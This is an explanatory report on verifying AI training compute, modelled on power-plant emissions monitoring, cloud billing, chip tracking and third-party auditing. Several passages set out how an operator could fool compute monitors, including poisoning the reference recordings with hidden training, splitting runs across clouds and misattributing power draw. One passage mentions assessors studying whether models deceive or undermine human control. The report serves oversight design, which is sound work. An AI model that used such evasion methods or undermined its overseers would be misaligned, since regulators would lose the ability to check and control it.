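An alarm means the chip did something undeclared, which need not be training. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI work, the program was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Inspectors would have to find the cause of each alarm, and an honest operator would have to declare every kind of work in advance. Kimpson tested only one small model on one chip, and none of the disguises adapted to the detector.

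### When the reference itself is wrong

Kimpson's method depends on the recordings of declared work, just as a stack test depends on the label of the gas cylinder. One set of recordings trains the program to recognize declared work, and another sets the alarm threshold, at a score that only 5% of the recordings in that second set exceed. Kimpson introduced faults into each set to see whether a verifier would notice.

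| Fault | Alarms on declared work | Hidden training | Known training job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle time and prompt reading missing from both sets | On for 99.97% of idle time | Detected, but among constant alarms | Not needed, since the alarms reveal the fault |
| Same, but with idle time in the threshold set | None | All 188 episodes missed | Flagged only 0.17% of the time, which reveals the fault |
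| A little training in the threshold set | No increase | Hardest disguise missed completely | Flagged over 99.6% of the time, so the fault stays hidden |
| Training makes up 7% of the teaching set | No increase | Training of the same kind missed | Reveals the fault if it is of the same kind |

If a type of declared work is missing from both sets, the fault is obvious because the alarm goes off whenever the chip does that work. If that work is only in the threshold set, its high scores raise the threshold, and the alarm does not go off during either declared work or training.

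A dishonest operator can deliberately cause the same lack of an alarm by training while the verifier makes the recordings. Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training, 90 seconds in total, to about 28 minutes of declared work in the threshold set. The program then completely missed the hardest disguise, a run in which training and inference shared the chip without pauses.

The verifier can check a monitor that has raised no alarms by openly running a training job and seeing whether the alarm goes off. This would reveal a badly damaged reference but not the 90 seconds of added training, because undisguised training is so unlike the declared work that it still scores above the raised threshold. A good test job would have to resemble declared work as closely as the hidden training does. To design one, the verifier would need to know how operators disguise training, which the program itself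 doesn't require.

It is better to keep the reference clean from the start, because no laboratory test can show afterwards whether an operator was training during part of a recording. The reference is easier to check at power plants, where EPA can send a suspect gas cylinder to a laboratory. For compute, the verifier should witness the recordings and spread them over several days, because a monitor using a reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

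### Metering training or ruling it out

A verifier who only had to establish that no training took place would not need to count operations. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes growing interest in this approach, under which a data centre may only run permitted models. Training verification instead allows the data centre to train within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP, and the verifier has to check that it stays within them.

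Verifying that chips run only inference is technically simpler than measuring training compute, because any training at all breaks the rule. The verifier needs no standard for counting operations, no correction for number formats and no accuracy limit near a threshold. Rerunning a sample of answers also takes much less compute than rerunning training steps. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests adding physical obstacles, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes so that a partly trained model never leaves them. The paper's guess is that any one of several such measures would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that developers would need at least a year to find a way around them. This assumes that AI doesn't rapidly speed up the research, although developers could still use their existing models under this scheme.

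Supporters also argue that the approach would make a pause in training less costly. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, because the verification tools aren't ready. Once they are, the data centres could go back to serving customers.

Lui doesn't consider inference-only verification useless, but warns against staking most technical and political effort on it. It would forbid all training, whereas training verification, though arguably harder, would allow some to continue. The laws in force in the EU and California allow training of any size and attach duties to the largest models, so a regulator there needs to know roughly how much compute a developer used for training. Proof that a data centre did no training would be of little use for a developer that trains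 models openly.

Training is also hard to separate from inference, because reinforcement learning relies on a model's own attempts at tasks, and producing those attempts is inference. A data centre that seemed only to serve users could produce these attempts and send them elsewhere for training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes that verifiers recompute the data centre's outputs precisely enough that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry such hidden data.

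*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes metering compute by chip time instead of operations. Each company would log every job with its user, chips, hours, model and data. It would publish the share of its compute that went to each purpose, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures. In the paper's example, research that makes models more capable takes up 66% of a company's compute without a limit and 20% with one.

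Hours are easier to count than FLOP because nobody has to estimate utilisation. The difficulty is deciding what each job was for. Dean and Larsen admit that capability research is hard to define. Misclassified jobs and compute outside the company are among the evasions that worry them most. They consider their basic method too weak for companies under pressure to cheat, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. That would be within the usual limit for a stack monitor, though nobody has yet tested it on a company with a reason to cheat.

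Inference-only verification can't replace a meter for a regulator with a compute threshold, but it may be the best place to develop the tests. Both approaches need records that the operator can't alter, samples chosen afterwards and trusted hardware to repeat the work. AI 2040, a plan that Lui discusses, would start with inference and move to verified training later. The risk is that governments may have to limit training before anyone has solved the storage and rounding problems of repeating it.

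## What is the equivalent of the stack when training runs in the cloud?

Almost all the sulphur dioxide from a boiler leaves through its stack, so one monitoring system there can measure it. AI training has no single equivalent point. A run can be spread across several data centres and cloud companies over many months, and the same chips may be used for other customers in between. Power plants have a milder version of this problem, because some boilers share a stack and some have more than one outlet.

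### Shared and bypass stacks

J. J. Keller's *Special provisions for monitoring emissions from common, bypass, and multiple stacks* (2023) reprints the federal rule on these cases in full. If every boiler on a shared stack is in the Acid Rain Program, the owner can either monitor the stack and report the combined emissions, or monitor the duct from each boiler to the stack.

It is harder if one of the boilers is outside the program. The owner can still monitor the duct from each covered boiler. If it monitors only the shared stack, it has four options:

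- bring the other boiler into the program voluntarily
- report all the gas as if the covered boilers had produced it
- monitor the other boiler separately and subtract its emissions
- propose another way of dividing the total and ask EPA to approve it

The subtraction is accurate only if both monitors are accurate. Suppose the shared stack emits 5,000 pounds of sulphur dioxide in an hour and the other boiler produces 3,000 of them, which leaves 2,000 for the covered boilers. If the other boiler's monitor reads 5% high, the owner subtracts 3,150 and reports 1,850, which is 7.5% too low. The owner therefore gains when this monitor reads high, which reverses the usual incentive. For this reason, the rule includes a general requirement that the calculation not underestimate the covered boilers' emissions. If the subtraction gives a negative number for an hour, the owner counts it as zero, according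 to EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025).

A bypass stack lets gas avoid the main stack, for example when the scrubber breaks down. The owner can install a second monitoring system there or measure the gas with the reference methods. An owner who uses the bypass only for start-ups, emergencies and maintenance may leave it unmonitored, but must then normally report the maximum potential concentration for every hour that gas passes through it. For the scrubber-equipped plant in the earlier examples, this is 1,800 parts per million instead of about 200. EPA considers this appropriate because most scrubbers remove at least 90% of the sulphur dioxide, so gas that avoids one is much dirtier.

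If a boiler sends its gas to several stacks, the owner measures each and adds up the results. All these rules rely on ducts being large, fixed and few, so an inspector can compare them with the plant's drawings.

### A training run has many outlets

A developer might pretrain a model in one data centre, fine-tune it in another company's a month later, and do the reinforcement learning in a third. The compute totals in EU and Californian law include this later training, so somebody has to add up the compute used at each site, as the owner of a boiler with several stacks adds up the emissions from each. But only the developer knows which jobs went into the same model.

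A cloud company's bills are still useful because they set an upper limit on how much compute a customer could have used. Chips that can do 10^15 FLOP/s need at least 2.8 million chip-hours (one chip in use for one hour) to perform 10^25 FLOP. If a customer rented fewer chip-hours, the cloud company could rule out a run above the EU threshold without looking at the customer's code, as long as the chips couldn't run faster in another number format.

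The check fails if the customer splits the work among cloud companies. If it rents 2.5 million chip-hours from each of three companies and achieves 40% of the chips' top speed, the total is about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, yet each company would clear the customer based on its own records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could help regulators, recommends standard reports that a regulator can combine across companies.

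That study also stated that training a large model required chips in one place, but this limit is becoming less reliable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that progress in distributed training will let many data centres effectively act as one, and that groups of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. If each chip runs at 40% of 10^15 FLOP/s, 5,000 chips perform about 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days, so two such groups would pass the EU threshold in a month.

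One way to deal with this is to build something like a duct. Chips training a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to change its parameters, whereas the text sent to users is small. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips, but very slow connections to everything outside it. The group could still answer users' questions, but not efficiently join a large training run. This seems better suited to a treaty that bans large runs than to the laws in the EU and California, which permit them.

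### Many customers on one cluster

A cluster that serves several customers resembles a shared stack. A meter on its main power supply can at best help estimate the total computation, and the cloud company would then have to work out each customer's share.

Dividing a cluster's total compute among customers by chip-hours can give badly wrong figures. If two customers each rent half of a cluster that performs 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and one runs its chips at 45% of top speed while the other runs at 15%, the first performs 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the second 4 × 10^24. Dividing by chip-hours would assign each customer 8 × 10^24, which puts both below the EU threshold even though the first exceeded it.

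Part 75 guards against a similar mistake. The owner of boilers that share a stack can divide their total heat input according to how much electricity or steam each produces, but only if their fuels produce the same amount of gas per unit of heat. Similarly, chip-hours would be a fair way to divide computation among customers only if they all used their chips about equally hard and in the same number format.

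Cloud companies have a better option because they know which servers they assigned to each customer. They could put a meter on each server, like a monitor in each duct. This would cost more, but they wouldn't have to divide a total among customers afterwards.

### What a cloud company can see

Cloud companies already keep detailed records to bill customers, manage their equipment and show that they delivered the promised service. They also run the network, so they can measure how much data a customer's chips exchange. The table summarises what *Governing Through the Cloud* considers feasible and adds chip-hours, which are the basis of the bill.

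| What a regulator wants to know | What the cloud company can establish |
|---|---|
| Who the customer is | Probably the true identity, if the checks are rigorous enough |
| How many chips the customer used, and for how long | Both, since it charges for them |
| Whether a large job was pretraining or inference | Probably, from data it already collects |
| How many operations a large job took | An estimate, by one of several methods |
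| Which code and data the customer used | Nothing, unless it looks at them directly |

The last row causes the most trouble for a compute threshold, because whether a job counts depends on its purpose, which chip-hours don't show. The cloud company also can't tell whether a job continues training that began on another company's cloud. Confidential computing might eventually let a customer prove these facts without revealing its code.

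A regulator could connect jobs across cloud companies if the developer supplied a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's parameters at the start and end of each job. If the fingerprint at the end of one job matched the one at the start of another, both jobs belonged to the same model. The developer could break the link by changing the parameters slightly between jobs, so somebody would have to check the fingerprints against the work itself.

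### Who would report

Part 75 makes a plant's owner and operator responsible for its emissions data. In the cloud, one company owns the chips and another owns the model. The EU and California place their duties on the developer, the only party that can add up the total compute used to train a model.

*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes using the cloud company as an additional check on the developer. The developer would tell the cloud company what it used the chips for, such as to train several small models instead of one large one. The cloud company would compare this with its own records and report any inconsistency. It could also refuse to provide chips for a run above the threshold until the developer proved that it had notified the government. Banks already do something similar when they ask customers to explain unusual payments.

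The bill makes this arrangement more trustworthy than either company's declaration alone, because the cloud company wants to be paid for every chip-hour and the customer doesn't want to pay for hours it didn't get. The two would have to falsify their accounts together to understate the customer's use. They would be more tempted to do so if the cloud company had invested in the customer.

This check is missing when a developer trains on its own chips, because nobody sends a bill. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that such companies should not escape the rules by calling their use "internal". They would need a meter that somebody else can verify.

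If a regulator discovers an undeclared run, it must also decide whom to blame. Baker and colleagues suggest using as evidence whether the cloud company met its duty to report. The company would normally notice a violation on its own chips before an outside verifier did, so a prompt report would direct suspicion to the customer, while silence could mean the company was involved.

### Declared jobs, spare capacity and hidden data centres

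Baker and colleagues would first require companies to declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for. A verifier would then have to check three things, each with a rough counterpart at a power plant.

| What the verifier checks | Counterpart at a power plant | Possible methods |
|---|---|---|
| Declared jobs ran as described and followed the rules | Testing the monitor on the main stack | Re-execution, and tests of the model and data |
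| Known chips did no large undeclared jobs | Making sure no gas escapes through an unmonitored bypass | Compute accounting |
| No large clusters exist that nobody declared | Looking for a power plant that never registered | Tracking chips, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies |

All three checks have to work, because a well-informed cheat would target the weakest one. The chance of catching the cheat is therefore roughly the chance that this check succeeds. If a verifier had a 95% chance of detecting a false declaration but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, better re-execution would hardly help.

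A developer could also spread a violation over more than one category. It might perform 6 × 10^24 FLOP using the spare capacity of declared chips and another 6 × 10^24 in a hidden data centre. Each part would be below the EU threshold, but the total would exceed it. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this with a safety margin, such as setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

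Clusters of AI chips also do non-AI work, such as scientific simulation, much as a boiler outside the Acid Rain Program may share a stack with boilers inside it. The operator could move this work to other kinds of chips, which would be like giving the outside boiler a separate duct. Otherwise the verifier needs to confirm what the work was, perhaps by inspecting the code if it isn't sensitive.

### Compute accounting

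Compute accounting is meant to catch undeclared work on known chips. The verifier calculates how much computation the chips could have done in a given period, subtracts all the verified jobs, and checks whether the remainder is large enough for a violation.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A data centre has 100,000 chips, each of which can do 10^15 FLOP/s. In 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds, they could perform

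100,000 × 10^15 × 2.592 × 10^6 = 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

If the verifier can account for all but 5.9% of this, the unexplained part is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or one and a half times the EU threshold. The data centre could therefore have trained an entire regulated model that nobody declared. Kimpson and colleagues calculated the 5.9% figure for a power meter on an A100 after adding nearly every restriction they considered.

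A hidden run probably wouldn't reach the chips' top speed. At 40% utilisation, 5.9% of the chip time would yield only 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and a run of 10^25 would need 9.6%. But the verifier can't measure the utilisation of a job it doesn't know about, so a cautious verifier would assume a higher figure.

How large an unexplained share matters depends on the size of the data centre and the length of the period. The figures in the table are for the same kind of chip, running at top speed.

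| Chips | Period | Capacity | Share that could hide 10^25 FLOP | Share that could hide 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 days | 2.6 × 10^25 | 39% | Impossible |
| 100,000 | 30 days | 2.6 × 10^26 | 3.9% | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 30 days | 2.6 × 10^27 | 0.39% | 3.9% |
| 100,000 | One year | 3.2 × 10^27 | 0.32% | 3.2% |

As in the last row, a patient developer could train slowly for a year on capacity the verifier has not accounted for. To rule out a run at the EU threshold, the verifier would have to account for more than 99.6% of the chips' capacity. California's threshold of 10^26 is ten times higher, so ten times as much capacity could go unaccounted for. As data centres grow, though, any fixed threshold becomes a smaller share of their capacity, and the verifier has to account for a larger share.

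### How to account for a job

The verifier has to decide how much of the chips' capacity each declared job used up. Baker and colleagues describe three methods.

The simplest converts a job's verified operation count into chip-hours:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (top speed per hour × utilisation).

Here the declared operations are those the training algorithm needs, not counting repeats. The verifier compares the result with the hours the chips were active, which an ordinary electricity meter can show.

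The verifier has to guess the utilisation, and a wrong guess can cast suspicion on an honest operator or leave room for a hidden run. Suppose the 100,000 chips were active for the whole month, or 72 million chip-hours, and the operator declares a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the verifier assumes 50% utilisation, it will attribute 44 million chip-hours to the run. If the chips only achieved 40%, the run took 56 million, and an honest operator has about 11 million hours it can't explain, enough for 2 × 10^25 FLOP at the assumed 50%. If the verifier instead assumed 40% and the operator secretly achieved 50%, the operator could use the same 11 million hours for a hidden run.

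Baker and colleagues therefore want the verifier to assume the highest utilisation achievable in practice. If an honest operator falls short, the verifier could help make the operator's software more efficient, perhaps in return for part of the savings. This has no parallel at a power plant, where EPA does not need to know how well the boiler runs. Such help would also mean giving valuable know-how to a competitor or another country.

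The second method estimates how many operations the chips executed, for example from their power draw, and subtracts the declared ones. This is difficult because the energy used per operation varies, and because chips also execute repeated calculations that operators don't declare. The verifier could limit how many calculations an operator may repeat, but a strict limit would slow training.

This method also lets a dishonest operator choose between different explanations for the same power draw. Baker and colleagues give an example with two kinds of work, A and B. Judging by its power draw, one server could have done either 100 operations of A or 200 of B, and a second server either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator claims 100 of A on the first and 100 of B on the second, but actually did 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. It can produce all the results it declared, and it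 has done another 200 undeclared operations. The verifier could reject combinations of claims that would use the two servers inefficiently.

The third method compares the chips' power draw or network traffic over time with the pattern expected from the declared job, and counts only the hours that match as explained. Kimpson's comparison of supply current with earlier recordings is an early version. An operator might still finish the declared job in fewer chip-hours while imitating its usual pattern, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem.

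### Thresholds and caps

The same accounting error has very different consequences under an emissions cap. If plants that emit 100,000 tons fail to report 5.9% of those tons, emissions are 5,900 tons higher than the accounts show. That is a serious error, but it stays at 5.9% whether the unreported tons came from one boiler or fifty.

If the threshold applies to each model separately, the unexplained 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could be a thousand small experiments that don't matter to the regulator or one large model that should have been subject to special duties, and the size of the gap doesn't show which.

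The verifier should record when and where unexplained chip-hours occurred, as well as how many there were, because the pattern may help show whether they could have been used for a large training run. If 5,900 neighbouring chips have no recorded work for a month, they could have trained a model together. The same number of chip-hours scattered over 100,000 chips in gaps of a few minutes would be far less useful, because a large job would spend much of each gap loading its data.

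A regulator could also copy the treatment of bypass stacks and assume the worst by counting all unexplained operations towards the operator's largest declared model. In the example, this would push any model over the EU threshold, however small. An honest developer might accept that if its accounts were nearly complete. But in a shared data centre, the unexplained hours may not belong to any particular customer, and counting them against one would be hard to justify. At a power plant, by contrast, the owner of the bypass stack has to surrender the extra allowances whatever the cause.

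A cap on a company's total compute would suit this kind of accounting better, because the regulator could add unexplained operations to the company's total without knowing which model they belonged to. But the EU and California chose thresholds because they want to identify particular models, and a cap would also restrict companies that trained many harmless models.

### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for large buildings with heavy power use, because undeclared data centres may be hard to detect and few companies take part in making advanced chips. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave.

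The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025. If each chip had a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and ran at 40% of it, together they could perform about 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days. The chips are presumably spread over many places, and the estimate of their number is very uncertain because it has to include undetected smuggling. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale gives smugglers another opportunity.

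CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, assessed whether methods for checking the location of exported chips are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only visits by inspectors and a method based on pings met all four criteria. The rejected methods included satellite positioning, inventory software, video inspections and mailing chips to an inspector.

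A ping is a short message that the chip must answer. Trusted servers in known places measure how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key. If a smuggler extracted the key, a computer in the approved country could reply for a chip that was somewhere else.

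CSET's team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of inspections and pings. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Inspections are still needed to find out what happened when a chip replies from the wrong place or stops replying.

The study concludes that location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a considerable but manageable cost. It also warns that the checks' shortcomings have received too little attention. For a compute regulator, the main limitation is that a chip in the right building can pass the check while training an undeclared model. A system for exported American chips would also miss chips made elsewhere.

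Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built a similar tool, which could estimate what country a chip is in from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Customers would choose whether to install the software, so a smuggler could leave it out, though it would still help an honest company keep track of its own equipment. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make location verification compulsory.

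### Chips that stay put while the customer is elsewhere

A company doesn't need to smuggle chips if it can rent them abroad. Chinese AI companies have used Nvidia chips in data centres outside China without importing them, The Business Times reported in November 2026. Checking the chips' location would not reveal this, because the chips are where they should be.

US export rules increasingly address this by restricting chips according to who uses them as well as where they are. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026 guidance that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China or has an ultimate parent based there, even if the chips go to a third country.

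A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, goes into more detail on remote use. The rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026), covers exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China and Macau. The buyer must check its customers' identities and prevent unauthorised remote access. The licence applicant must list remote users who are based in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent company is. An independent laboratory must also test each shipment to confirm the chips' capabilities. BIS requires this test in order to check the exporter's description, but compute accounting would need the same information, because any capacity above a chip's official specification would be missing from the accounts.

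Since 19 November 2026, exporters have also needed licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The rule gives data centre owners a strong reason to know who their large customers are and how much computing power they use.

These rules could therefore produce some of the records that compute accounting needs, especially a list of chips, locations and large users. But they are meant to keep computing power from certain countries, and they don't require anyone to count operations or connect jobs to models. They also don't apply to an American developer that rents chips from an American cloud company.

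## Who would certify, inspect and pay for compute monitors?

A power plant's owner buys the stack monitor, pays for its upkeep and usually hires the crew that carries out the RATA. EPA writes the test methods, sets standards for the crews and reviews the results. If an AI regulator copied this arrangement, developers would choose and pay the people who test their compute monitors. Evidence from India suggests that such an arrangement can fail badly unless somebody also checks the testers.

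### Competent testers

Some bad tests come from incompetent testers. When EPA tightened its rules for RATA crews, it said there was strong evidence that companies routinely sent out poorly trained testers (EPA, 2011). It cited an earlier report on New Jersey, where state officials had made significant corrections to 57% of stack tests and testers had to repeat at least part of 28% of their test programs. Voluntary standards had failed for 30 years, partly because plants often hired the lowest bidder.

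Testing companies must now certify that they follow ASTM D7036, an industry standard for stack testers. At least one person on site must have passed an exam, normally set by an outside body, on the methods in use. Only about 30% of the roughly 400 American stack-testing companies in 2011 employed anyone with this qualification.

However, a testing company can show that it follows the standard with just a letter signed by its own senior management. EPA considered requiring outside accreditation but saw no evidence that it worked better. A RATA also remains valid if the testing company turns out to have broken the standard, as long as the test itself met Part 75's rules.

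EPA is stricter with the suppliers of calibration gas. In audits in 2003, 2009 and 2010, it had a laboratory analyse a blind sample of cylinders from each supplier. About a tenth of the gas components missed the 2% accuracy requirement, and between 39% and 57% of production sites had at least one failure. A compute regulator could check chip manufacturers the same way, by anonymously buying a few chips of each model and testing their counters. US export rules already require an independent laboratory to test some shipments of AI chips, so some laboratories should already have some of the necessary skills.

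### Verifiers in California

California adds another check for greenhouse gases. The California Air Resources Board's *Regulation for the Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* requires most industrial sites to report once they emit 10,000 metric tons a year. Sites that emit more than 25,000 metric tons generally also need an accredited verifier to check the report. Power plants that report carbon dioxide under Part 75 have to report to the state however little they emit.

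In California, the company hires the verifier, but the state accredits verifiers and restricts which companies they can work for. A firm that helped design a company's emissions reporting system within the past five years can't verify that company's reports. A company must also change verifiers after six years in a row with the same one.

The regulation also deals with companies that say they are below a threshold, which the AI compute laws handle poorly. The state can ask any company to prove within 20 days that it is exempt. A site whose emissions fall below 25,000 tons also needs a verifier for at least the first year they do. Under a similar rule for compute, if a company had enough chips to cross the threshold, a regulator could ask it to show that none of its models had done so.

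### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant has chosen and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement in a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

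The existing system had safeguards much like California's. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify firms that filed inaccurate reports.

Yet when independent teams measured pollution at the same plants, they found that 29% of audits under this system had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

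For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits called back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, an auditor's fee depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

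Auditors in the new system reported pollution readings 50% to 70% higher than auditors in the old one, and were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives rather than from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because they expected the regulator to receive more accurate reports and knew it saved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters.

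### Which change made the difference

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that paying for accuracy improved reporting further in the second year, but that evidence doesn't come from random assignment.

They argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor with a higher fee could still take a bribe if nobody checked the audits. Back-checks alone would leave auditors with a reason to be lenient, since plants could keep hiring the ones they liked. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements. A compute regulator should therefore be wary of adopting only the cheapest change.

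The result also casts doubt on whether accreditation and rotation are enough, since Gujarat had both. They may work better in California, where the authorities can probably enforce them more strictly. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other countries or industries.

Back-checks would be fairly easy to copy for compute, because a second team could repeat some of the first team's reference workloads or re-executed training steps. If an auditor falsified five results and the second team repeated a random 20% of the tests, it would have a 67% chance of checking at least one of the false results. With ten false results, the chance would be 89%. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations today could test a compute monitor on a large training cluster, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the first year.

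### Who checks AI companies today

In 2026, some AI companies began to let outside assessors work inside them. At Anthropic, six people from the nonprofit METR received laptops, office space and much the same access as the company's own risk teams. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto METR's reports but can remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of its models' architecture.

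METR has already seen some of Anthropic's compute records. Between August and October 2026, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff reviewed internal data on training compute and concluded that faster growth in compute did not explain the acceleration. They also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this check midway. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, although a bank can't cancel part of an examination.

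METR took no payment for this work, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free. But an assessor can depend on a company in other ways. METR acknowledged that criticising the company's redactions could affect its future access. One team member had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is closer to the old system in Gujarat. Anthropic chose Accenture to test its models and safeguards and will pay the firm directly, although Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but that neither exists yet. No standards define what such evaluators may see or must report.

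OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on publication, conflicts of interest and discussions with employees. The assignments are narrow. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception.

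OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but thinks the access falls short of the promise. In early December, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

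The table compares these arrangements with government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation, tests advanced models, mostly with the developers' cooperation.

| Who checks | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who can withhold findings | Compute records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | METR took no payment for its study of research speed | Anthropic, on terms that vary by project | METR has seen some, but did not audit them |
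| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI, by agreement with each | Unclear | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Apparently not included |
| EU AI Office | EU law | Public funds | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets | It can demand them |
| UK AI Security Institute | The government, though developers grant access | Public funds | Depends on its agreement with the developer | Apparently not a routine part of its tests |

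Only the EU AI Office has clear authority to demand compute records, but it has few staff to examine them. The private assessors have more people inside the companies, but they mostly study things other than compute.

Compute might be easier to audit than safety. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that AI companies don't make standardised claims about safety that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. A compute total is at least a definite claim, once a regulator has settled which operations count.

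### What could be public

American law protects companies' trade secrets but makes an exception for emissions data, so anyone can look up a large power plant's hourly figures. This lets researchers and neighbours look for problems that EPA has missed. Competitors can learn little from the figures about how to build a better power plant.

AI companies have more to lose from disclosure. Anthropic describes information about its compute and training as commercially sensitive, and even one number can help a rival. Suppose a developer publishes a total of 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP and a rival guesses that the model has 400 billion parameters. By dividing the total by six times the number of parameters, the rival can estimate that the developer trained on about 26 trillion tokens. If the regulator published only that the total was between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the rival's estimate would range from 21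 to 42 trillion tokens.

A regulator could divide the information roughly as follows.

| Public | For the verifier only |
|---|---|
| Whether a model is above the threshold, and a broad range for its compute | The exact total, the number of chips and the dates |
| Whether the monitor passed its tests, and how large its error was | Hourly readings and details of the test jobs |
| The share of chip-hours that the verifier could not explain | The list of jobs and the purpose of each |
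| Who tested the monitor and who paid | Code, training data and model parameters, preferably only inside a secure facility |

The disadvantage is that the public would have to trust the verifier. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers therefore can't check the main conclusion. But METR could disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

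That improves on some earlier terms. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. A verifier of compute should at least be free to say that a monitor did not pass, or that a company withheld records. Outsiders could not repeat the verifier's work, but a second team with the same access could repeat some of it, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

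### What it would cost

Checking the companies that test stack monitors and supply their calibration gas has been cheap. EPA estimated in 2011 that its competence rules for testers would add $68 to $549 to the cost of a relative accuracy test audit (RATA), depending on the size of the testing company. It estimated that the program that checks calibration gas would cost each production site about $7,200 a year, or about $2 per cylinder sold, when a cylinder of a common mixture cost between $225 and $665.

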